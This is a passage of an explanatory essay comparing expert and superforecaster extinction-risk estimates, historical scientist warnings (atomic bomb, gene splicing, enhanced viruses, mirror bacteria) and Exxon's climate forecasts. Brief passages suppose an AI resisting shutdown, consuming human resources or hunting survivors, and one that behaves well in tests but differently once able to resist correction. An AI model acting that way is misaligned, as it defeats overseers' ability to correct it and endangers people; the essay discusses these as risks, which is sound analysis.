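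It is hard to reward people for correctly forecasting extinction, because nobody would survive to receive the reward. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher the closer they came. The organizers also offered prizes for well-argued explanations. The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that participants who predict other people's opinions well can score highly even if they are bad at predicting the future.

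### The estimates for each hazard

The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute, and the pathogen figures come from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The nuclear figures and the totals come from the institute itself. Each ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| Hazard | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Ratio | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Ratio |
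|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 | 0.85% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Climate change | Not asked | Not asked | – | Not asked | Not asked | – |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

The climate row is empty because the tournament's climate questions covered topics such as temperatures and the price of clean hydrogen. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, with no team debate, because the organizers worried that written arguments about how a virus could kill everyone might suggest methods to an attacker.

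The specialists gave higher estimates of extinction risk than the superforecasters for every hazard. The ratio of the specialists' estimate to the superforecasters' is almost the same for AI as for nuclear weapons. If AI experts were especially prone to exaggerate their subject, we would expect their ratio to be unusually high, and it isn't. The ratio of 100 for engineered pathogens is large, but only seven biorisk experts took that survey, so their median is one person's answer.

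Part of the AI experts' 3% therefore probably reflects how specialists forecast rather than anything specific to AI. Dividing 3% by the nuclear ratio of 7.4 leaves roughly 0.4%, assuming that the superforecasters are right about nuclear war and that AI experts overestimate by the same factor as nuclear experts. Even then, extinction from AI would be more than five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

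The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The ratio is about the same if we compare the AI experts' estimate for AI with the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear weapons. Overrating the danger of their own subject could explain the AI experts' high estimate, but not why the superforecasters, who had no such specialty, also ranked AI first.

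The nuclear results also suggest that people overrating the risks in their own subject explains only part of the gap. Experts on other subjects put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.19%. The nuclear experts' estimate was 2.9 times that figure, and the superforecasters' estimate was lower than it by a factor of 2.6. So roughly half of the gap between nuclear experts and superforecasters, measured in multiples, remains when the nuclear experts are replaced by experts on other subjects. Both groups of experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%.

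### Why AI stands out on extinction but not on catastrophe

The median nuclear expert gave an 8% chance to a disaster that would kill hundreds of millions of people. This is close to the threshold in the Effective Altruism Forum contributor's test, a 10% chance of a billion deaths. The sample included only 13 nuclear experts, but their answers make it harder to argue that AI is the only field whose experts see a serious chance of disaster.

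AI stands out for the implied chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction estimates by their matching catastrophe estimates gives about 18% for AI, compared with about 2% for nuclear weapons. The same calculation for the experts gives 25% and 7%. These figures are crude, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the median person's view, but the difference is large in both groups.

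Forecasters who doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone pointed out that most of the targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. A war would affect those places mainly through nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

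Some participants made the same point about remote places when they discussed AI, arguing that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of killing people who live far from everyone else. Others replied that an AI might try to prevent people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that humans need to live. Unlike a nuclear war, which has no goal and ends when the fighting stops, an AI with a reason to kill people could keep looking for survivors, if such an AI is possible at all.

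Nuclear forecasters had a longer record to work with, but it ruled out very little. Most of them said the base rate of nuclear catastrophe was zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some then used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in *n* years could still have a yearly chance as high as about 3/*n*. For the 77 years since 1945, that upper limit is nearly 4% a year, which would add up to about a 95% chance by 2100.

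Published estimates of the chance that nuclear war will cause extinction or a comparable disaster within roughly the next century range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a more than 300-fold difference. The objection that AI forecasts lack a proper reference class also applies, to a lesser degree, to forecasts of nuclear extinction.

### Who the experts were

The nuclear and pandemic experts mostly study their hazard rather than build it. Williams describes the 14 biorisk experts as mainly graduate students and policy researchers. Health security was their most common specialty, and only one worked in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. The experts are closer to AI safety researchers than to the machine learning authors who answered the AI Impacts surveys. We can't learn from the tournament what a warhead designer thinks about nuclear war, or what a virologist who modifies pathogens thinks about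 engineered ones.

The experts may also have been more worried than other people in their fields. Williams told a reader that the biorisk experts were probably more concerned about extinction than a sample of people at a global health security conference, because the organizers had recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction is a common topic. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

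This weakens the comparison. If the organizers had recruited thirteen ordinary arms-control officials, the nuclear estimate might have been lower, and the AI experts might have looked more unusual. But ordinary AI researchers might have given lower estimates too.

People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing a lot about neural networks is little help in estimating the risk from nuclear missiles, so the estimates probably depend on more than the evidence about each hazard. Some people may think the world is more fragile than others do. If those who think it is more fragile are also more likely to specialize in disasters, we should expect specialists' estimates to be high whatever the disaster.

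One of the tournament's teams had this problem with research on nuclear winter. It thought most of the work came from people who had campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether they had started campaigning because their models alarmed them or had looked for alarming results because they already supported the cause. The surveys of AI researchers leave a similar doubt.

### Which group to believe

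The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts, but this doesn't prove that their numbers are right or that the experts' extra worry is bias. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.24%, though that was only five people. But Hadshar warns that the superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group, and many of them had already spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

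The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides a better test by scoring 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

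The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' forecast and 60 times the actual amount. In both AI and green technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only on AI.

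Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own field. People's accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship to how much long-term risk they saw. A good record on short-term questions, the usual reason for trusting superforecasters, therefore gives little reason to prefer their estimates of extinction risk to the experts'.

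The superforecasters' answers also depended on how soon they expected powerful AI. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and on this assumption they put the chance of human extinction by then at 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters said 3% and the experts 7%, little more than twice as high. Someone who has since become more confident that such AI will arrive by 2070 would have reason to raise the superforecasters' original estimate.

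The organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among various risks to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given lower estimates.

#### Later studies of AI and nuclear risk

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, perhaps because the debates were clumsy. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. The institute then tried a more intensive debate about AI with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their views hardly moved closer together.

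Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. Asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, including the death of half of humanity, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the skeptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when things might go wrong. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% by 2100 may still think AI is quite likely to cause a disaster eventually.

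The institute has also revisited nuclear war, and specialists were again more worried than superforecasters. PAX sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) reports that superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 1%, well below the experts' estimate. The median expert thought a secure emergency communication network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, compared with 15% for the median superforecaster. This fits the idea that people who study a problem tend to give higher estimates of both the danger and how much the available solutions would help, though two numbers aren't enough to establish it.

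### Climate scientists

Climate scientists are the most relevant experts for a comparison with oil, but there is no comparable survey of how likely they think human extinction is. Surveys of climate scientists cover temperature instead. In 2024 the Guardian questioned 380 senior authors and editors of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Nearly four in five expected the world to warm by at least 2.5°C above preindustrial levels this century, and almost half expected at least 3°C. Governments have agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C.

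Many of these scientists expect famine, conflict and mass migration, so they are clearly frightened. But nobody can turn a forecast of 3°C of warming into a probability of extinction without a theory of how it would kill the last survivors.

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* in 2022 that scientists have studied the worst possible outcomes of climate change far too little. They wanted researchers to take seriously the chance of very high warming, and to study how crop failures, disease, extreme weather and war might make one another worse. They didn't claim that extinction from climate change is likely. Warming might also make it harder to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Research teams can easily miss these indirect effects if each studies one kind of damage at a time.

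If Kemp and colleagues are right, we can infer little from the lack of extinction estimates by climate scientists about how high those estimates would be. AI researchers have given such estimates partly because AI Impacts keeps asking for them. Still, Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from climate change at only about one in 1,000. A survey of IPCC authors using the tournament's definitions would show whether they agree with him and fill the empty row in the table.

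### Nanotechnology scientists

In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared the American public's views on nanotechnology with those of leading American scientists and engineers who were helping to develop it. The experts were more optimistic than the public about the benefits, but also more worried about pollution and new health problems. The public worried more about losing privacy and jobs.

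The scientists had something to lose if people came to fear nanotechnology, but they still reported more concern than outsiders about some of its dangers. This was probably because they knew how little anyone had tested the health effects of very small particles, while most of the public had barely heard of such particles. So insiders don't always play down the risks of their work, and AI researchers are not the first to worry more than the public about part of what they make.

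But the nanotechnology scientists worried mainly about pollution and health, where toxicologists can measure the harm and regulators can limit it. They were less concerned about the possibility, which some people had imagined, that tiny machines would destroy the world by copying themselves until they had consumed everything. This makes the scientists a good precedent for insiders who admit to risks, but not for insiders who expect extinction.

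## Scientists who warned about their own work: the atomic bomb, gene splicing and mirror bacteria

The nanotechnology scientists worried mainly about pollution, but some physicists and biologists have asked whether their own work could kill everyone. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that the people behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk sounded like "a score of modern-day Oppenheimers". J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Calo didn't mean it as praise, since he suspected that market forces were part of the reason they spoke.

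### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion to start, the energy might heat the surrounding air until the reaction spread across the world. Robert Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Bethe told the story in an interview that John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

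The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, most of which passes through the surrounding air without heating it. The physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. They used the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure of a number, and the factor still stayed above 1, although it fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures. By their figures, heating enough air to such a temperature would take more than a thousand tons of bomb fuel, burned with perfect efficiency, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

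Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out this argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. But Bethe said the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their report's case convincing. He also notes that the report allowed for a remote chance that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and never estimated the probability of disaster.

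In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the estimated chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the estimate was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made his number up and that it was "far, far too large".

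Even if Compton's limit of three in a million was invented, it suggests how much risk he was willing to accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three in a million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. The AI researchers' median of 5% is more than 16,000 times as high as that limit, although it also covers disempowerment. Kent thinks Compton's limit was much too loose. He calculates that a limit consistent with the rules on radiation hazards would be about one in a million billion per year.

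The physicists went ahead because they had convinced themselves that the danger was practically zero. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises them for checking but doubts that they checked well enough. Wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and the scientists had reason to want a reassuring answer. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because a material they had thought inert reacted. A threefold error would not have undermined the case for testing the first bomb, which was more than 100,000 times too small to heat the necessary volume of air. AI researchers have no comparable calculation of the danger from their own work.

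### What the Chicago scientists wrote in secret

By 1945 many of the scientists were more worried about what governments would do with the bomb. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and secretly patented it. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, studied his record for a report that MIRI summarized in *New report* (2015). She found that he had correctly predicted several important things, including that such a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing bombs. But Szilard also helped persuade President Roosevelt to support the research, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

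On June 11, 1945, Szilard and six other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a secret document, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent a nuclear arms race. The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

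The scientists feared sudden attacks that would kill tens of millions of people and destroy the largest American cities, but they did not predict extinction. They thought Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack because those countries' people and industries were, or could be, spread over so much land.

In July, Compton had the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll its scientists on how to use the bomb. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in a memo to Compton, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

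| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the most effective military way to make Japan surrender quickly, at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States, with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
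| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can quote this survey, as they can surveys of AI researchers. Of these scientists, 87% accepted full use of the bomb against Japan, at least as a last resort, but 85% wanted something other than immediate full use. The most popular option was vague, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty field or an army base.

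On July 17, the day after the first bomb test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. They warned that a country that used the bomb first might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Szilard asked Teller to collect signatures at Oppenheimer's laboratory in Los Alamos. Oppenheimer, whose name is now associated with scientists who speak out, told Teller that scientists should leave the question to Washington, and nobody at the laboratory signed.

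The petition never reached Truman. According to Ord, its main effect was to encourage General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, to take action against Szilard and fire many of the other signatories. Signing therefore had much worse consequences for them than for the AI company employees who petitioned for a possible slowdown in July 2026, some of whom were joined by their chief executive.

The public knew nothing about any of this before Hiroshima, and physicists' public statements in July 1945 would have suggested that they had no worries at all. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by scientists from the project, published the Franck Report on May 1, 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that even then officials cut passages that were political rather than technical. One deleted sentence seems to have warned that other nations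 might come to see America as a budding Germany. The poll came out in the *Bulletin* in February 1948, according to Boing Boing's *The Manhattan Project Poll on the Use of Atomic Weapons, July 1945* (2008). The full petition came out only in 1963.

Few of the scientists who warned about the atomic bomb stopped working on it. Many had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but most stayed after Germany's defeat. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944, was a rare exception.

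### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called gene splicing or recombinant DNA. They hoped to use it to make medicines such as insulin but feared accidentally creating diseases that could infect laboratory workers and spread to the public, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. Many of these researchers were biochemists, who, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, had less experience than microbiologists in handling biological hazards.

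Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would give bacteria new combinations of toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, with DNA that could copy itself. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science.

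Some researchers thought the drawbacks of caution were too great. At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He said scientists who believed in their mission should "accept some risk", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports. Companies were interested too, but the industry was tiny, and Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, was founded only in 1976.

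In February 1975 about 150 people met for four days at Asilomar, a conference center in California, with 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, to let gene-splicing research resume under strict rules. Laboratories would match their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, using both physical barriers and organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. The United States issued official guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

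Regulators relaxed the rules because the evidence was reassuring. Biologists found that genes move between species in nature, which made the experiments seem much less strange. The biologists who had said there was little to fear were mostly right. Over the next twenty years, scientists did millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health from the technique. Precautions may have prevented some accidents, but they can't explain the whole record, because most of those experiments took place after the rules had loosened.

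The false alarm delayed the restricted experiments by about seven months. It did little harm, partly because biologists could test their fears in small steps, using weakened organisms, without risking an epidemic. AI developers can also test their systems in small steps, but a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently once it has the power to resist correction.

### The dispute over enhanced viruses

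Biologists were much more divided in 2014 over experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Supporters hoped the work would show which natural viruses might start a pandemic, while critics feared an altered virus would escape. In July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked laboratories to curtail the experiments until experts had weighed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely.

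The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that year that a laboratory doing such work with a dangerous flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did such experiments, replied in 2015. He calculated that an escape leading to further spread would happen at his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years, a rate at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

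Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic by multiplying the rate of recorded infections among workers in American high-security laboratories by the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Fouchier considered those records a poor guide to his laboratory, which had extra safeguards, so he lowered the risk estimate to account for them. An average can overstate the danger in an unusually careful laboratory, but multiplying the effects of safeguards works only if they fail independently. If four safeguards each fail one time in 100, multiplying gives a one in 100 million chance that all four fail together, but a single careless manager might defeat all of them.

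Experience will not settle the argument soon, because even if each laboratory had a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, ten laboratories could work for ten years with about a 90% chance of causing none. The United States paused funding for some of the experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, after introducing a new review system.

Fouchier, who did the experiments, gave the reassuring estimate, while Lipsitch and Inglesby, who worked in neighboring fields, gave the alarming one. People usually expect a researcher whose work is under attack to rate its risks lower than others do. That makes the high estimates from AI researchers more surprising, because they are judging a technology they are helping to build.

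### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems and antibiotics depend heavily on the shapes of molecules, so they might not work against it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either.

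In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. They wrote that nobody should create them, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers" (quoted in Common Dreams). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the threat as an existential risk to humanity.

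Some of the signatories had wanted to make mirror life themselves. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, they had assumed that it would hardly interact with ordinary life and so be harmless, but changed their minds after discussing the dangers in more depth. Their warning is therefore better evidence of sincerity than one from people who had always opposed the research.

But they were giving up fairly little. The field was small and poorly funded, and success was probably decades away. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that scientists had neither the ingredients nor the recipe for mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that, by most accounts, mirror bacteria have few potential benefits. Mirror molecules that can't reproduce may be useful as drugs, and the scientists did not ask anyone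 to stop making those. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, accepted that the scientists were sincere but thought some might have other motives too.

Other scientists questioned the biology. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one critic's complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that might help. The critic could be right, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, but making one to find out could cause the disaster.

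The warning seems to have worked so far. People involved in the effort wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still trying to create mirror bacteria, and that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating mirror life after meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. That year a German advisory body on biological safety reviewed the scientists' analysis, and more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The synthetic biologist John Glass has called for laws against making mirror organisms, because a voluntary halt lasts only as long as everyone agrees to it.

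### Which case is most like AI

| Fear | How far off the danger seemed | Money at stake | Did the work stop? | Was the fear right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb igniting the air | About three years | Government war spending | No | No |
| A nuclear arms race | A few years | Government war spending | No | Yes, but no nuclear war so far |
| Gene splicing | Immediate | Grants and a very young industry | Partly, for about seven months | Mostly no |
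| Enhanced viruses | Immediate | Grants and careers | Partly, while US funding was paused | Unsettled |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably decades | Very little | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Unknown |
| AI | Disputed | Trillions of dollars | No | Unknown |

These cases show that AI researchers are neither the only scientists to warn about their own work nor the first to worry that it could kill everyone. They are unusual because many of them put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more and keep building anyway. The physicists continued working on the atomic bomb after deciding that it couldn't ignite the air, while the biologists who took the danger of mirror life seriously stopped working towards it.

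The table can't show how often such warnings come true. It has only a few cases, chosen because people remember them, and nobody keeps a list of scientists who worried privately, decided they were wrong and said nothing.

The atomic bomb probably resembles AI most, because the people building it also believed that a rival would build it if they didn't. Most carried on even after that rival had lost. The physicists also disagreed about what caution meant. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi thought it was "conservative" to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume one would happen and prepare for it. Ord has seen AI researchers and safety experts talk past each other in the same way. If the bomb is the right model, we should expect warnings from insiders to have little effect unless governments agree to act on them.

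But the Chicago scientists feared what people would do with a weapon that worked as intended, while many AI researchers fear a system that does something nobody intended. Mirror bacteria are a closer match in that respect. They too could spread beyond anyone's control, and scientists have to judge them without any record of past disasters. Those who prefer this comparison can point out that researchers gave up a goal they had cared about because they found the arguments convincing. But those researchers had little to give up, whereas AI already has more than a billion users, and a company that stopped developing it would lose a lot of money.

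Skeptics about AI risk have good reason to compare AI to gene splicing instead. Its inventors feared a powerful new technique with great commercial promise, and their fears faded as they learned more. Their experience is a fair warning against treating experts' alarm as proof of danger. It is a weaker argument against slowing down, because the biologists paused the riskiest experiments and agreed on rules for resuming them before they learned that they had been too worried.

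## What oil company scientists knew and what petroleum professionals said

The biologists who worried about gene splicing and mirror bacteria took their warnings to the public. Scientists at oil companies also foresaw harm from their industry's product, but they mostly told their managers and other scientists. Meanwhile, company leaders told the public that nobody could be sure of the harm. The oil industry's history can therefore help us judge how much to infer when people in an industry don't sound afraid.

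A few oil company scientists studied the climate, while executives and lobbyists did most of the talking in public. A much larger profession of petroleum geologists and engineers found and extracted the oil, and most of them had nothing to do with climate research.

### Early warnings

In 1954 scientists at the California Institute of Technology privately told the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, that burning fossil fuels was probably adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Five years later Edward Teller, who had once asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air, warned oil executives about global warming at a conference at Columbia University. He predicted enough warming "to melt the ice cap and submerge New York". Benjamin Franta, a historian of the industry, found the transcript in a Delaware archive, as he recounts in The Conversation's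 *What Big Oil knew about climate change, in its own words*. Geoffrey Supran, who studies how oil companies talk about the climate, quoted the speech to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024.

People inside the industry repeated Teller's message. In 1965 the API's president, Frank Ikard, summarized a report by the US president's science advisers at the API's annual meeting, saying that time was running out to save the world's people from the catastrophic consequences of pollution, according to Franta's *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (2018). In 1968 the API's pollution consultants advised it that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. By the late 1970s Exxon staff were writing that there was "no doubt" that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was a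 growing problem. The Exxon report is included in DeSmog's *In Their Own Words* (2021), which presents a dozen of Franta's favorite industry documents.

Franta found that the API was already playing down the threat in public in August 1980, in a booklet on energy policy. The API acknowledged that some scientists were concerned about large concentrations of carbon dioxide, but described the gas as harmless "in itself" and pointed out that nature produces a lot of it.

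These documents show what people in the industry heard, but not whether they believed it. An executive could have heard Teller's speech and thought he was exaggerating. Forecasts by a company's own scientists are better evidence of belief, because the scientists had to commit to numbers.

### How good Exxon's forecasts were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts of global temperature with what happened. It covered 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by staff of Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature forecasts in all, because some gave several for different levels of emissions. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four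 from outside research.

The first test compared the warming per decade in each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019. A forecast passed if uncertainty in the forecast and in the temperature record could explain the difference, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed (63%). If we count each graph or table once, however many forecasts it contained, 10 of 12 passed (83%).

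This test can be unfair to a good climate scientist. Someone might understand the atmosphere perfectly and still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much oil and coal people would burn. The second test therefore measured how much warming each forecast gave for a given amount of extra heating:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius, ΔF is the extra heating caused by people in watts per square meter, and 3.7 is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming per doubling. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, Supran and colleagues estimated the heating with a standard formula, in which C₀ is the starting level and C the later one:

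ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Suppose a forecaster expected 0.6°C of warming as carbon dioxide rose from 340 to 410 parts per million. The formula gives about 1 watt per square meter of extra heating, so the implied response is about 2.2°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. We can compare this figure with the real climate's response even if carbon dioxide never reached 410. Of the 16 forecasts, 12 passed this test.

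Vague forecasts pass both tests more easily than precise ones. The two graphs that failed the first test were among the only three forecasts published without a range of uncertainty. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of a prediction of no change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than "no change" scores zero. The Exxon forecasts averaged 67%. Beating "no change" is not very hard on a warming planet, so a more useful comparison is with 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists, which averaged 69%. The two sets also predicted almost the same warming, 0.20°C per decade for Exxon's and 0.19°C for the others.

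Exxon's scientists were about as good as other climate scientists, and they don't seem to have known anything that outsiders didn't. They worked with academics and used similar models, so very different answers would have been surprising.

### What company leaders told the public

The table compares some of the scientists' results with public statements, all from Supran and colleagues.

| Subject | What company scientists concluded | What the company or its leaders told the public |
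|---|---|---|
| When human-caused warming would become detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (median of 11 documents from 1979 to 1985) | In 2004, that uncertainty still limited anyone's ability to judge the human role |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 rather than 450 parts per million | An extra 1.3°C of warming (1982) | Chief executive Rex Tillerson, 2015: unknown, because "the models simply are not that good" |
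| A coming ice age | Warming from carbon dioxide would overwhelm any natural cooling (1977) | Lee Raymond, 1997: some of the "prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| How much carbon people could burn before warming passed about 2°C | A limit consistent with current estimates (five studies, 1982 to 2005) | Nothing that Supran and colleagues could find |

An internal Exxon memo from 1988 set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions", much as cigarette companies had done since the 1950s. The uncertainty ranges given by Exxon's own scientists were only slightly wider than those of academics (21% against 16%), and they excluded the possibility that people weren't warming the planet.

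"Private knowledge" is a slightly misleading name for what the scientists knew. Five of the twelve documents with forecasts were peer-reviewed publications that other climate scientists could have read, and Exxon's researchers spoke openly to other specialists. People who got their information from the company's advertisements, press releases and chief executives heard something different.

ExxonMobil rejects these conclusions. When the study came out, a company spokesperson replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and quoted a New York judge who had praised the diligence of its staff. In 2019 the judge had cleared the company of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. His ruling provides little evidence about whether the company's scientists' forecasts in 1982 matched its advertisements in 2000.

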